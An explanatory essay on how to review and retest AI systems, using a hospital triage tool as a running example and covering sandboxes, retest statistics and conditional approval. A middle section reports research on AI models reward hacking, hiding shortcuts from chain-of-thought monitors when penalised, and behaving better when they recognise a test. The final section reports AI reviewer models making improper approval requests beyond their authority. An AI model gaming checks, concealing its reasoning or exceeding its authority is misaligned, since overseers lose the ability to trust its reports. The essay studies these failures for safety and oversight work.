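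The board reviewed 41 proposals in its first year and eventually cleared them all. Of the 26 researchers who answered a survey, 58% felt that the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. With so few responses, the true share who felt influenced could plausibly be anywhere from 37% to 77%. The survey recorded researchers' impressions, so it could not show whether the projects went on to do less harm. There was also no comparison group of funded projects that had not been reviewed.

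The lack of refusals could mean that the threat of losing the money was enough, or that everybody knew the board would say yes in the end. The researchers could also change their projects easily because they had not started yet. They could add a sentence about data from minority groups to a proposal in an afternoon, while the triage vendor would have to collect the notes and retrain its model.

The second review decides which AI tools Stanford's hospital adopts. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan et al., 2024) reports the hospital's assessments of six tools. The team looked for ethical problems, estimated each tool's costs, and simulated how useful it would be given how much of its output staff could act on. If the triage tool marks 40 patients as urgent and the nurses can see only 15 of them quickly, even perfect ratings will help less than the vendor promises.

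Two of the six tools moved on to planning and implementation. The hospital may have turned down the other four for reasons other than safety, such as high cost or too little benefit. To find out whether the review protected patients, the team would have to follow the adopted tools and compare them with similar ones at a hospital without such a review.

### What regulators gain, and who gets in

The best argument for sandboxes is that regulators learn things that developers would not put in an application. TORTUS let the MHRA publish the finding that a fifth of its notes contained out-of-scope content even with its safeguards on. A company would hesitate to volunteer that figure to a regulator about to decide whether it could sell the product. Safety managers likewise told friendly mine inspectors about hidden hazards.

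Regulators can also admit what they don't know. One developer told the Nottingham evaluators that official guidance often just paraphrases the law, whereas in the Airlock "we can actually venture into the grey". If that leads to better rules, hundreds of products that never entered a sandbox could become safer, even if the participating products did not improve at all.

The participants, however, were not a representative sample of the market. They volunteered, and the organisers then picked those that were ready to test. The Nottingham evaluators noted that the chosen developers already had well-developed ideas about the problems they wanted to solve. Such companies probably need coaching least. In the second phase, 76% of applications came from small businesses and only 8% from large companies, so the MHRA also learned less about how a large developer would behave.

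The admission rules also favour interesting products over dangerous ones. Singapore looks for applications that add new knowledge, and the MHRA looks for products that raise a regulatory problem. These rules are sensible for a learning exercise, but less so if the aim is to have fewer dangerous systems in use. If a sandbox had already examined one triage tool that fails patients who use interpreters, it would have little reason to admit the next ten with the same fault.

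Participants also gain publicity. Developers in the first phase of the Airlock listed a higher public profile and greater legitimacy among the benefits. TORTUS promotes the Shell on a web page headed *MHRA AI Airlock Phase 2 Report*, where it promises "unrivalled safety", names hospitals that use the product and says the Shell removes 93.1% of hallucinations. In the Airlock's real consultations, the share of unsupported text fell from 3.0% to 1.0% with the Shell on, a reduction of about two-thirds. The two figures may measure different things, but a hospital manager could easily conclude that the regulator had endorsed the higher one.

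A sandbox could limit this by making participants agree to conditions on advertising. For example, it could require anyone who mentions the programme to name the version tested, state that the regulator did not approve it and link to the full results. The hospital should ask the triage vendor for the exit report itself, and check that it covers the version on offer and that someone other than the vendor ran the tests.

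A lottery among qualified applicants would deal with self-selection, and the Airlock's second phase had about seven applicants for every place. But sandboxes are small. Suppose 20 products got in and 20 did not, and a held-out test a year later found a serious fault in 4 of those that got in and 8 of those that did not. The sandbox would seem to have halved the number of faulty products, yet a gap at least that large would appear about 30% of the time even if the sandbox had no effect. Several countries would have to pool their results over several years to get a clear answer.

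A sandbox that cannot refuse systems can reduce the number of dangerous ones in use only if developers fix their products or regulators write better rules. It avoids displacement, because developers have no refusal to get around. But TORTUS was already in everyday use in British clinics while the Airlock tested it, and a developer that learned of a serious fault through such testing could keep selling its product unless the regulator used its ordinary powers.

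## Retesting a system after a fix

Suppose the triage vendor retrains its model on third-person notes and sends the hospital version 3.3. The committee must then check whether the interpreter fault is gone. This is harder than finding the fault, because the vendor knows what the committee looks for and has seen some of the notes it used. The tool can therefore do much better on a retest but hardly any better on real patients. Even an honest vendor may retrain the tool until it rates all the sample notes correctly and then believe the problem is solved.

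### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the committee tries version 3.3 on 30 new notes from heart-attack patients with interpreters, and the tool rates every one as urgent. This could happen even if the fix did nothing. Version 3.2 missed only 1 in 12 of these patients, so it would have had a (11/12)³⁰ chance, or about 7%, of rating all 30 as urgent.

More generally, a tool with a true failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of handling n cases without a failure. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n tests without a failure, the committee can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. With 30 notes the limit is 10%, which is higher than the rate that caused the complaint. To show that the tool misses no more than 1 in 50, the committee needs about 150 notes without an error.

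A good tool that misses only 1 patient in 200 would still fail a rule of no errors in 150 notes about half the time. If the committee allows one error, it needs about 240 notes for the same confidence, and the good tool passes two times in three. A single hospital may not see 240 heart-attack patients with interpreters even in several years, so it would probably have to pool records with other hospitals.

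### Several tries at the same test

Let b be the chance that an unsafe system passes one test by luck. If it gets k independent tries, the chance that it passes at least once is

1 − (1 − b)ᵏ

If an unsafe system passes each try independently with probability b = 0.1, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once in five tries and a 65% chance in ten. To keep that chance at 10% over five tries, a committee needs a test that an unsafe system passes only about 2% of the time.

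The formula assumes that chance affects each try independently. If the vendor resubmits an unchanged tool that always gives the same answers, and the committee uses the same notes, the tool will fail again. But the committee may draw new notes each time, or the tool's answers may vary from run to run. The vendor can also retrain the model from a different random starting point, which changes many borderline ratings without making the tool better.

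A coached vendor learns something from each failure, so it does not have to rely on luck. Even a bare score can tell it enough. For example, a committee might test a system on 1,000 notes, half of them urgent, and tell the vendor only the percentage of correct answers. If the vendor submits 200 sets of random guesses, about half will score slightly above 50% by chance. The vendor can keep those sets and give each note the answer that most of them gave. This combined submission will score about 60%, although it is useless for any other note.

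Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described this trick in *The Ladder* (2015), along with a defence for machine-learning competitions. Their leaderboard shows a new score only if it beats the entrant's previous best by a set margin. Otherwise it shows the old score again. In the example above, luck typically moves a score by about 1.6 points, so a margin of five points would hide nearly all the useful differences between the random guesses.

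Cynthia Dwork and colleagues showed in *The reusable holdout* (2015) that honest analysts can fool themselves in the same way. They generated random data in which no method could predict the labels better than a coin toss. When an analyst used the same held-out data both to choose variables and to judge the result, the accuracy seemed to be 63%. In the hospital's case, their remedy would have the vendor report its own test results and the committee simply confirm them, unless the committee's held-out results differ by more than a set margin. If they do, the committee reports its own figure with a little random noise added, so the vendor learns about the held-out notes only when its own results are off.

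In practice, reusing a test often does less damage than these examples suggest. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2019), by Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues, compared public and hidden test scores in more than 100 competitions on the website Kaggle and found little substantial overfitting. However, prizes depended on results on the hidden data, so competitors had good reason not to tune their entries to the public test, unlike a vendor that only has to pass the hospital's test.

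AI leaderboards have a related problem. Chatbot Arena ranks models by having people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Shivalika Singh and colleagues reported that a few large companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good, the best of their scores will on average be about two standard errors too high. Singh and colleagues also submitted two identical copies of one model, and they got different scores. The Arena's operators disputed parts of the analysis, but the best of many scores still tends to be too high. A buyer who sees a good test result should ask how many versions the developer tried to get it.

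### A hundred systems

An invented example shows how these problems affect a whole review programme. Of 100 systems under review, 40 have a serious flaw. The first test catches 32 of those 40 (80%) and never fails a sound system. Pass-fail review therefore releases 60 sound systems and 8 flawed ones.

With coaching, the developers of the 32 systems try to fix them. Suppose 70% of the fixes are genuine. On average, 22.4 systems then become sound and the other 9.6 get cosmetic fixes. A retest that reuses much of the first test might catch only half of the cosmetic fixes, while a held-out test might catch 80%.

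| | Flawed systems released | All systems released | Share flawed | Flawed systems in use if half of those refused deploy anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass-fail | 8 | 68 | 11.8% | 24 |
| Coaching, retest catches half | 12.8 | 95.2 | 13.4% | 15.2 |
| Coaching, held-out test catches 80% | 9.9 | 92.3 | 10.7% | 13.8 |

As long as refused systems stay out of use, coaching with the weak retest releases more flawed systems than pass-fail review, and a larger share of the systems it releases are flawed. Coaching with the held-out test lowers that share from 11.8% to 10.7% but raises the number of flawed systems released from 8 to 9.9. A programme could truthfully report only the share, which makes coaching look safer than pass-fail review, or only the number, which makes it look more dangerous.

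Whether the share or the number of flawed tools matters more depends on what people would use otherwise. If every emergency department is going to buy some triage tool, additional sound tools will displace flawed ones, and the share better indicates how many patients are at risk. If each extra tool goes to a department where experienced nurses would otherwise have done the rating, the number matters more. Neither figure includes the good that the 22.4 repaired systems may do, which could be substantial.

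Coaching is safer than pass-fail review if half of the refused systems go into use anyway. Pass-fail review then leaves 24 flawed systems in use, while coaching leaves 15.2 with the weak retest and 13.8 with the held-out test. Of the 27.2 systems that pass the weak retest, 4.8 (18%) have only cosmetic fixes, so coaching with that retest is safer if more than 18% of refused systems are deployed. With the held-out test, the threshold is 8%.

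So far each developer has had one retest. If those with cosmetic fixes can try three times, with a new cosmetic fix and the same odds each time, the held-out test lets through 49% of them instead of 20%. The number of flawed systems released rises to 12.7, almost the same as with one try at the weak retest. A hospital therefore gains very little from a held-out test if it allows unlimited attempts.

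In all three rows of the example, 8 of the flawed systems released had passed the first time. Retesting after a fix can't catch these systems, because the first review found nothing for their developers to fix. A committee with spare held-out cases should use some of them on tools that passed easily.

### Rejecting a model or training against the detector

This problem is worse for developers of general-purpose AI models, because they can build a test into training. Training repeatedly adjusts a model's weights to improve its score. If that score includes the result of a safety test, training will push the model toward passing the test, possibly in ways that have nothing to do with safety.

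MacDermott's *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different* argues that developers should use a misalignment detector to discard models and keep it out of training. In the example, a developer has many ideas for training an aligned model, meaning one that pursues the goals its developers intended, but only 10% of the ideas work. The detector passes 90% of aligned models and 10% of misaligned ones. Of 100 models trained from random ideas, 9 of the 10 aligned models pass, and so do 9 of the 90 misaligned ones. If the developer discards each model that fails and tries another idea, the first model to pass has a 50% chance of being aligned. This takes five or six training runs on average.

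The developer could instead add a penalty for failing the detector and train until the model passes. MacDermott thinks the chance that the model is aligned would then stay at about 10%. The example assumes that every misaligned model that fails is very close to a misaligned one that passes, so a small change to the weights is enough to pass.

Suppose Alice and Bob each want to give a million pounds to someone who speaks French. Alice asks strangers on the street to translate a sentence, and the first person who manages it probably speaks French. Bob puts the sentence and the prize on a poster, so anyone who walks past can look up the translation. His winner is no more likely to speak French than anyone else who passes the poster. A vendor that can run the hospital's test in its own office is in the same position as the people who read Bob's poster.

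This doesn't contradict the formula for repeated tries, in which every extra attempt makes the result less trustworthy. That formula describes one unsafe system tested repeatedly, whereas MacDermott's developer starts afresh each time and may get a sound model. If none of the developer's ideas work, the formula applies again, and a misaligned model will eventually pass.

A reader of MacDermott's essay similarly objected that ideas tend to succeed or fail together. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of the ideas work and a 50% chance that 20% of them do. A model that passes on the first attempt then still has a 50% chance of being aligned. But if five models fail and the sixth passes, the chance is only 34%, because the failures make it more likely that the developer has no good ideas. For the same reason, the committee should take a vendor's earlier failures into account, even when the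 latest version is new.

The numbers in the example are also optimistic. MacDermott calculates that if 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as the others, a model that passes has a 2% chance of being aligned. Frontier models are so expensive to train that no company would throw away dozens of them.

A reply, *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, points out that training on a test can sometimes produce better models. By Bayes' rule,

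odds that a passing model is aligned = (chance that an aligned model passes ÷ chance that a misaligned one passes) × odds before the test

Training on the test usually makes a pass weaker evidence of alignment, but it can improve the odds that the model is aligned in the first place. In MacDermott's example, an aligned model is 9 times as likely to pass as a misaligned one, and the odds of alignment before the test are 1 to 9, so a pass gives even odds. If training on the test made it worthless but raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60%, the developer would be better off, because a model that passed would have a 60% chance of being aligned instead of 50%. This is most plausible early in training, when a model may be too weak to fake the result. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* also argues that training on imperfect measures of good behaviour can help to produce it.

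These arguments are mostly about how best to build a safe model. A reviewer has to judge a finished one, and a test the developer trained on is less useful for that, even if the training did some good. The practical solution is to share some tests with the developer for training and keep others for the decision. This works only if the two sets have different weaknesses. If one nurse wrote all the notes, for example, the vendor's cosmetic fix for the shared notes might also work on the held-out ones, and then holding them back would achieve nothing.

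### Penalties that hide shortcuts

Many AI models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to catch cheating. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues used one OpenAI model to monitor another's reasoning for reward hacking during coding tasks. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing the task properly, for example by writing code that merely satisfies the tests. Monitoring the reasoning could work far better than monitoring only actions and final answers. When they also used the monitor's verdicts to train the model, a little training helped, but with too much, the model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

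Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), describes a similar effect in a small training run that was not part of any production model. A penalty for shortcuts also affected what the model wrote in its reasoning. Words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that point to hacking became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them in its reasoning rose from 11.2% to 36.4% over the run.

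Anyone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. If the number of shortcuts actually rose by 26%, the number the model didn't mention roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate. This is good evidence, though from only one small run, that the penalty caused the omissions. It is weaker evidence that the penalty made shortcuts more common, since they may become more common during training with or without a penalty.

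The damage does not seem inevitable. OpenAI also accidentally graded its models' reasoning, and presented evidence that this had not made the reasoning less useful for monitoring. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis. The research group FAR.AI found that using lie detectors in training could make models either more honest or better at evasion.

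A reviewer who wants to rely on a model's reasoning therefore has to know whether the developer trained on it, and the developer may not know. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists several cases where this happened by mistake. In the most recent, Anthropic exposed about 8% of Claude Mythos's written reasoning to the reward function, which scores the model during training. The error also affected two other models and went unnoticed for a long time. A reviewer should ask for the training logs as well as the developer's own account.

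### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave well in a retest because the situation looks like a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Bronson Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or doing badly on purpose. On tests unlike those used in training, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the written reasoning often mentioned that this might be a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness and more common when they reduced it. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in ordinary use, and it is hard to tell how much.

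Fixing faults can make them harder to detect. Developers sometimes use "honeypots", invented situations that tempt a model to misbehave. If they train the model on honeypots, it may learn to recognize them, according to Redwood Research's article on Anthropic. The reviewer would then learn less from the next set of honeypots, especially if the same process produced both sets.

The triage tool probably can't detect that it is being tested, but it may still perform better on the test than in ordinary use. If the committee writes its own test notes, they may be longer and tidier than what nurses type at four in the morning, and the vendor may tune the tool to tidy notes. Making the test as much like ordinary use as possible is the best protection against both problems. The committee can also run the new version silently on current patients and compare its error rate with the rate on the retest.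 A large gap would suggest that the tool has been fitted to the test.

### A retest procedure

Before it looks at any new results, the committee should ask the vendor to explain what caused the fault. A good explanation makes predictions about the old version. If third-person notes are the cause, version 3.2 should also miss heart attacks when an English-speaking husband describes his wife's symptoms, but it should do well on interpreter notes that quote the patient in the first person. The committee can check both predictions in an afternoon. If they fail, retraining on third-person notes is unlikely to solve the problem, and the vendor can avoid spending a month on it.

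Researchers are still working out how to find the root causes of faults in large models. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a way to measure which training pressures make a trait such as dishonesty more or less common. If methods like this work on the largest models, a developer could change the part of training that caused the fault instead of penalising its symptoms. Until then, a developer may have to admit that it does not know the cause. In that case, the committee should put less trust in a good retest result and rely more on limits on how people use the system.

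The committee has to prepare its held-out cases before it gives the vendor the first finding. It could divide its interpreter notes into one set for coaching and several sealed sets for retests. The sealed sets should include cases that a narrow fix would miss, such as notes that never use the word "interpreter" or notes in which a neighbour or a child translates. Once the committee has explained a failure on a sealed note to the vendor, it should move that note to the coaching set. Coaching uses up test cases, so a committee that plans to help many vendors needs a steady supply of new ones.

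The committee should also run the new version on the notes the vendor has seen. If the tool gets 99% of those right but only 90% of the held-out notes, the fix is at least partly specific to the notes the vendor has seen. If both scores are equally poor, the vendor has not fixed the fault yet, and more coaching may help.

Regression checks come next. They test whether the fix has broken something that used to work, such as the tool's ratings of small children. The committee might run the new version on 100 notes about seriously ill children and treat six or more errors as a warning. If the error rate had risen from 1 in 50 to 1 in 12, the committee would detect the increase about 85% of the time. If the rate hadn't changed, there would be a false alarm less than 2% of the time.

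AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, are harder to check because they can act differently on every run. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for them: pass, fail and inconclusive, which means there were too few runs to tell a real change from chance. Detecting a drop of ten percentage points takes about 100 runs per scenario, so 50 scenarios need 5,000 runs. For a complex agent, at $5 to $15 a run, testing each new version costs $25,000 to $75,000. In Bhardwaj's experiments, stopping as soon as the evidence was clear reduced the number of runs by 78%. The committee should decide beforehand how to treat an inconclusive verdict, because a vendor in a hurry will want to count it as a pass. If the fault can kill someone, the verdict should count as a fail until there is more evidence.

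Some fixes require repeating only some of the tests. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) ties each piece of evidence to one exact configuration of the system, gives it an expiry date and lists what it depends on. A change cancels only the evidence that depended on the part that changed. If the vendor retrains the model that reads the notes, the committee has to repeat its tests of the ratings, but it can keep its evidence that the tool reads temperatures in the right units. Nobody has yet tested whether this scheme leads to better decisions. It also requires an accurate list of dependencies, which is hard to draw up when one retrained model affects almost every rating.

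The committee should limit the number of attempts and tell the vendor the limit at the first meeting. If an unsafe tool has a 10% chance of passing each time, it has a 27% chance of passing at least once in three tries. To bring that back to 10%, the committee has to make each test strict enough that an unsafe tool passes only 3.5% of the time. Every version the vendor runs against a sealed set counts as an attempt, including one with a new product name.

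A limit will sometimes stop a vendor that was one attempt away from a genuine fix. The committee can grant an extra attempt if the vendor has found a new cause, can use it to predict correctly where the last version failed, and an unused sealed set is available. A vendor that has only retrained the model and hopes for a better score should not get one.

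## Approving with conditions and a deadline

Suppose version 3.3 of the triage tool passes every test but one, in which it still rates 3 of 40 heart-attack patients with interpreters as non-urgent. If the committee refuses the tool, thousands of patients for whom it works well will go without it, but if it approves the tool outright, some people will wait too long with a heart attack. Conditional approval is a middle option that can take several forms.

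The committee can limit who uses the tool or for what. It could exclude patients who use interpreters, or let a rating move a patient up the queue but never down. It can release the tool in stages, first in one emergency department and later in the others, much as OpenAI at first limited the release of GPT-5.6 in 2026. It can ask for extra monitoring, such as a weekly check of every heart-attack patient the tool rated non-urgent. Or it can let nurses use the tool now and require a fix by a set date.

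Only the limits protect patients while the fault remains. Monitoring reveals a missed heart attack only after the tool has missed it, and a deadline doesn't protect patients who arrive before it. A staged release works well for common faults but poorly for rare ones. If the first department sees two heart-attack patients with interpreters a month, and the tool misses 1 in 12 of them, there is a 59% chance that three months will pass without a miss.

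### Writing an enforceable condition

US government agencies often run computer systems with known security faults, as long as the owner keeps a "plan of action and milestones" for fixing them. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, requires at least one milestone for each finding, with an estimated completion date and the resources needed. Guidance for defence contractors, reposted in Truyo's *CA.L2-3.12.2*, suggests naming someone accountable for the whole plan and someone responsible for each step.

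A fault, an owner and a date are still not enough. The two sides also need to agree on a test that settles whether the fix is complete, and on what happens automatically if the vendor misses the date. For the triage tool, the committee might write:

> Version 3.3 rated 3 of 40 heart-attack patients with interpreters as non-urgent. Until the vendor fixes this, the software will hide its rating whenever a nurse records that a patient has an interpreter. The vendor's head of modelling is responsible for the fix, and the hospital's head of emergency nursing is responsible for keeping these ratings hidden. The vendor will submit a corrected version by 1 May. The committee will run it on 240 sealed notes from heart-attack patients with interpreters, pooled from several hospitals, and will accept no more than one non-urgent rating. It will also repeat all its earlier tests. This approval ends on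 31 May unless the committee renews it in writing. If it ends, the software will stop showing ratings for any patient, and nurses will rate patients themselves.

Most importantly, the approval ends unless somebody renews it. If the committee had to vote to switch the tool off, the vendor would ask for another month, nurses who had grown used to the tool would object, and doing nothing would be easiest. Google Play's deadlines were weaker because a faulty app could stay in the store after they passed.

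The hospital also has to be able to work without the tool. If nurses have stopped practising triage by hand, everyone will know that the committee can't let the approval lapse. The rule against rating patients with interpreters needs checking too, because it depends on a nurse remembering to record the interpreter. The head of nursing could count each month how many of these patients received a rating anyway.

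### Faults that defence contractors may not postpone

The US Defense Department certifies the cybersecurity of contractors that handle sensitive information. Its acquisition rule, published in the Federal Register (2025), allows a conditional status for up to 180 days at the top two of the three certification levels. A company can win contracts during that time.

The department limits which requirements contractors can postpone. Level 2 has 110 requirements, and a company loses 1, 3 or 5 points from a maximum score of 110 for each one it fails. SamSearch's *CMMC-AB Updates POA&M Rules for Level 2 Assessments* explains that a company needs at least 88 points and may postpone only one-point requirements, except for six listed in the rule. Ancitus' *Plan of Action & Milestones* describes one narrow exception for a requirement worth more than one point. So a company that fails 20 one-point requirements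 can get conditional status with a score of 90, while a company that fails a single five-point requirement usually can't, even though it scores 105.

At level 3, a company must meet at least 80% of the requirements, including seven that it may not postpone, according to the copy of the regulation at CustomsMobile. The seven include a security operations centre, an incident response team and a plan for risks from suppliers. Without the first two, a company might not notice an attack during its 180 days, or be able to respond to one. By the same reasoning, a hospital could let a vendor postpone fixing a clumsy screen layout, or even a known error in a group that the hospital has excluded, but require the logs, the alarm for missed heart attacks and the off switch before approval.

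An assessor checks the open requirements before the 180 days are up. If any is still unmet at the deadline, the conditional status expires. According to Ancitus, a company whose status expires gets no extension and has to start a new assessment. Under the acquisition rules in *Subpart 204.75*, a conditional status older than 180 days no longer counts as current, so officials do not have to decide whether to punish anyone.

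The closing assessment covers only the requirements that the company failed the first time. That would be too narrow for an AI model, because retraining it to fix one fault can cause another. It is too early to know how firmly officials will enforce the deadline, especially if the company that misses it is the only maker of an important part.

### Drugs approved before the proof is in

Medicine has the longest record of conditional approval. Since 1992 the FDA has granted "accelerated approval" to some drugs for serious diseases based on a surrogate endpoint, a measure such as a laboratory result or a scan that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. A cancer drug might qualify because it shrinks tumours, before anyone has shown that it helps patients live longer. The manufacturer then has to run a confirmatory trial while doctors prescribe the drug. If the trial fails, the FDA can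 withdraw its approval.

Patients have received drugs about three years earlier as a result, according to Healio's *Confirmatory study delay after FDA accelerated approval should be ‘cautionary sign’* (2025). About a third of cancer drugs have come through this route, and several have significantly lengthened patients' lives.

The trials are often late. According to *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a report by the health department's inspector general (HHS OIG), the FDA granted 278 accelerated approvals up to the end of 2021. Of these, 104 still had incomplete trials, and 35 of those had at least one trial past its original completion date. Four had trials between 5 and nearly 12 years late.

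The figure of 35 in 104 understates how common delays are, because the 104 include approvals whose trials were not yet due and leave out any whose trials finished late. A study reported by HCPLive gives a better measure. Of 100 trials that manufacturers had completed or should have completed by September 2021, 54 were late. Manufacturers had finished half of the late trials, typically about a year after the deadline.

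Anyone who tracks conditions can make a similar mistake by counting only the closed ones. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* measures how long cancer drugs take to reach a final outcome and leaves out those that had not reached one. This was reasonable for its purpose, but it excludes the approvals that stay open longest. A hospital that reported that vendors close their conditions in 80 days on average would also need to report how many conditions were still open.

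Some drugs turn out not to work. The inspector general found that 13% of accelerated approvals had ended in withdrawal, with half of those withdrawals since January 2021. The researcher Tibau Martorell told Healio that between 15% and 20% of the drugs are withdrawn after their trials show no benefit. These are successes in one sense, because somebody ran the trial and acted on the result, but patients had taken the drugs for years, perhaps with serious side effects and in place of something better. It is more worrying when nobody finds out whether a drug works. Between 2018 and 2021, Medicare and Medicaid spent more than $18 billion on 18 drugs with overdue trials.

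There is also some evidence that drugs approved through the FDA's faster routes have more safety problems. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA’s Accelerated Approval* cites earlier research in which the FDA more often took later safety actions, such as new warnings, on these drugs. This does not show that speed was the cause, because these drugs treat more serious illnesses, for which doctors accept harsher side effects.

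According to RAPS, Congress gave the FDA more power in 2022 to make sure a confirmatory trial is under way before it approves the drug, and required manufacturers to report progress every six months. Starting early probably matters more than the reports. Once a drug is on sale, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might not get it. Similarly, the hospital should have agreements with the other hospitals for its 240 notes before it grants the conditional approval, because afterwards nobody will rush to supply them.

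Criticism has continued since the reform. In a later report, quoted by Pharmacy Times (2025), the inspector general called the confirmatory trial the FDA's main guardrail but "limited in execution", and said that the agency struggles to withdraw approval from drugs that fail. This criticism rests partly on the inspector general's earlier work, so it is not yet a judgement on the new law. Under the defence rules, a contractor's conditional status expires on its own, whereas the FDA has to take a drug away from a company that wants to sell it and from patients who may believe that it helps them.

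### Sixty days to put things right in Texas

Some laws give every offender a period in which to fix a violation without punishment. Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, the state's AI law, the attorney general must notify a company in writing of the provisions it has allegedly broken, then wait 60 days before suing. The attorney general may not sue if, in that time, the company fixes the violation, states in writing that it has done so, documents the fix and changes its policies to prevent further violations. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Texas Legislature Passes Comprehensive AI Bill* notes that this right to cure has no end date.

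If the company does not fix the violation, it faces a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation that a court considers curable and $80,000 to $200,000 for each incurable one. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day. The daily penalty is what discourages delay, since even at the lowest rate it exceeds the maximum for a curable violation within a week.

The Texas procedure is much weaker than a conditional approval by a reviewer. The system is already in use, the cure provision doesn't limit its use during the 60 days, and the company supplies the evidence that it has fixed the fault. A false statement about the fix carries the same $10,000 to $12,000 penalty as not fixing it. A company could also wait for the attorney general's letter before doing anything, because a prompt fix then protects it from a lawsuit over the earlier violation. The legislature could have reduced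 this problem by allowing the 60 days only once for each kind of violation.

However, the law mostly covers deliberate misconduct, such as building a system to encourage suicide, so many ordinary faults never reach this stage. The triage tool's unintended errors with interpreters would probably not violate it. The law also protects a company that discovers its own violation through testing, including by trying to make the system misbehave. This gives companies a reason to look for faults, which the threat of fines alone might not.

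### Deadlines for the reviewer

A deadline can affect the reviewer's work as well as the applicant's. The FDA has target dates for deciding on new drugs. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) found that its approvals cluster just before these dates, and that drugs approved at the last moment had more safety problems later, including withdrawals and severe warnings. One explanation is that reviewers who run out of time approve drugs they would otherwise have examined further.

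Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, dispute this. They report clear errors in the data and say that the original analysis left out other plausible causes. After they corrected the data and accounted for those causes, the link between the deadlines and safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Therefore, a hospital should not treat the original result as established.

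Later work gives some support to the worry that deadlines make approvals less safe. In *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, Cohen, Gurun and Li (2021) studied informal deadlines in many countries. They found that drug approvals surge in December, at the end of each month and before national holidays, and that drugs approved then are associated with more hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths. The link is strongest for the drugs that regulators rushed most. The study avoids the dispute over the FDA's formal deadlines, but its finding is still a correlation. Companies may also time their applications, and drugs that arrive late in the year could differ from the rest.

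In a summary for the Cato Institute, Cohen and colleagues suggest that regulators could spread approvals more evenly over the year, or put some drugs from busy periods in a "holding tank" for a second review before final approval. The triage committee can do the first fairly easily by not letting all its conditions end on 31 December. In the condition above, it also gave itself 30 days between the vendor's deadline and the end of the approval. If the committee is late, it should extend the approval and keep the limit on interpreter patients, so that its delay doesn't cause a rushed retest or a sudden shutdown.

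### Three verdicts from one percentage

Some proposals for AI would set the verdict by formula. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, run an agent through a set of test scenarios and use the share that it passes:

- 95% or more: approved
- from 80% up to 95%: conditional, so that an authorised person must review the agent and sign before anyone deploys it
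- below 80%: rejected, and the software blocks deployment

The formula is easy to apply and hard to argue with, but the thresholds have little behind them. Tuan and Sanyal call them illustrative and have not compared them with how often deployed agents cause incidents. No agent in their pilot reached 95%. (Tuan founded the company that develops the platform.)

Chance also has a large effect when there are few scenarios, and the pilot generated them in sets of 30. An agent that would pass 90% of scenarios in the long run has an 18% chance of passing at least 29 of 30, which would earn it full approval. Tuan and Sanyal want scenarios to cover 95% of the regulatory requirements on the researchers' checklist before anyone issues a certificate, but the pilot's best generation method covered only 48%. An agent could therefore pass every scenario without being tested on the rest.

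An average also hides which scenarios the agent failed. Tuan and Sanyal describe an agent that screened new customers for a Vietnamese bank, in a trial where its decisions had no real effect. It handled 27 cases correctly but missed two matches with a United Nations sanctions list because a setting dropped the accents from Vietnamese names. The formula would give it about 93%, enough for a conditional verdict. Yet catching people on the sanctions list is the agent's main job, and the bank would have been legally liable for the misses. The defence department's approach is better here because it sets a minimum score and also lists faults that a high score can't offset.

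The middle verdict is also a weak condition. It requires a signature but not an owner, a date or a fix, so the authorised person would have to add those.

### AI reviewers that approve with conditions

Software can now conduct such reviews. In *The Last Human Gate*, Canale (2026) had three AI models review 300 fictional company projects, such as buying software or building an application. Each project went through five or six reviews, on matters like security, contracts and readiness for launch. When a model found a fault, it could request permission to approve the project with conditions. The surrounding software granted permission only if company policy allowed someone to accept that fault temporarily and the model had the authority to do so.

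| | Gemini 3.8 Flash | GPT-5.6 Luna | DeepSeek v4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests for conditional approval | 864 | 394 | 216 |
| Requests the software refused | 466 | 40 | 14 |
| Conditional approvals used | 398 | 353 | 202 |
| Used, out of 391 eligible reviews common to all three | 391 | 347 | 201 |

Gemini used conditional approval every time it was available in the common set, while DeepSeek used it about half the time. The rules also allowed a model to keep its original verdict, so neither was a mistake. Gemini reached an acceptable verdict in every review, but more than half of its requests were improper. In one project, it first left out a fault that was still open and then included one that policy did not allow anybody to accept. The software refused both requests, and Gemini correctly sent the project back for more work. An organisation would have been less safe if it had relied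 on the model to make only proper requests, without the software's checks.

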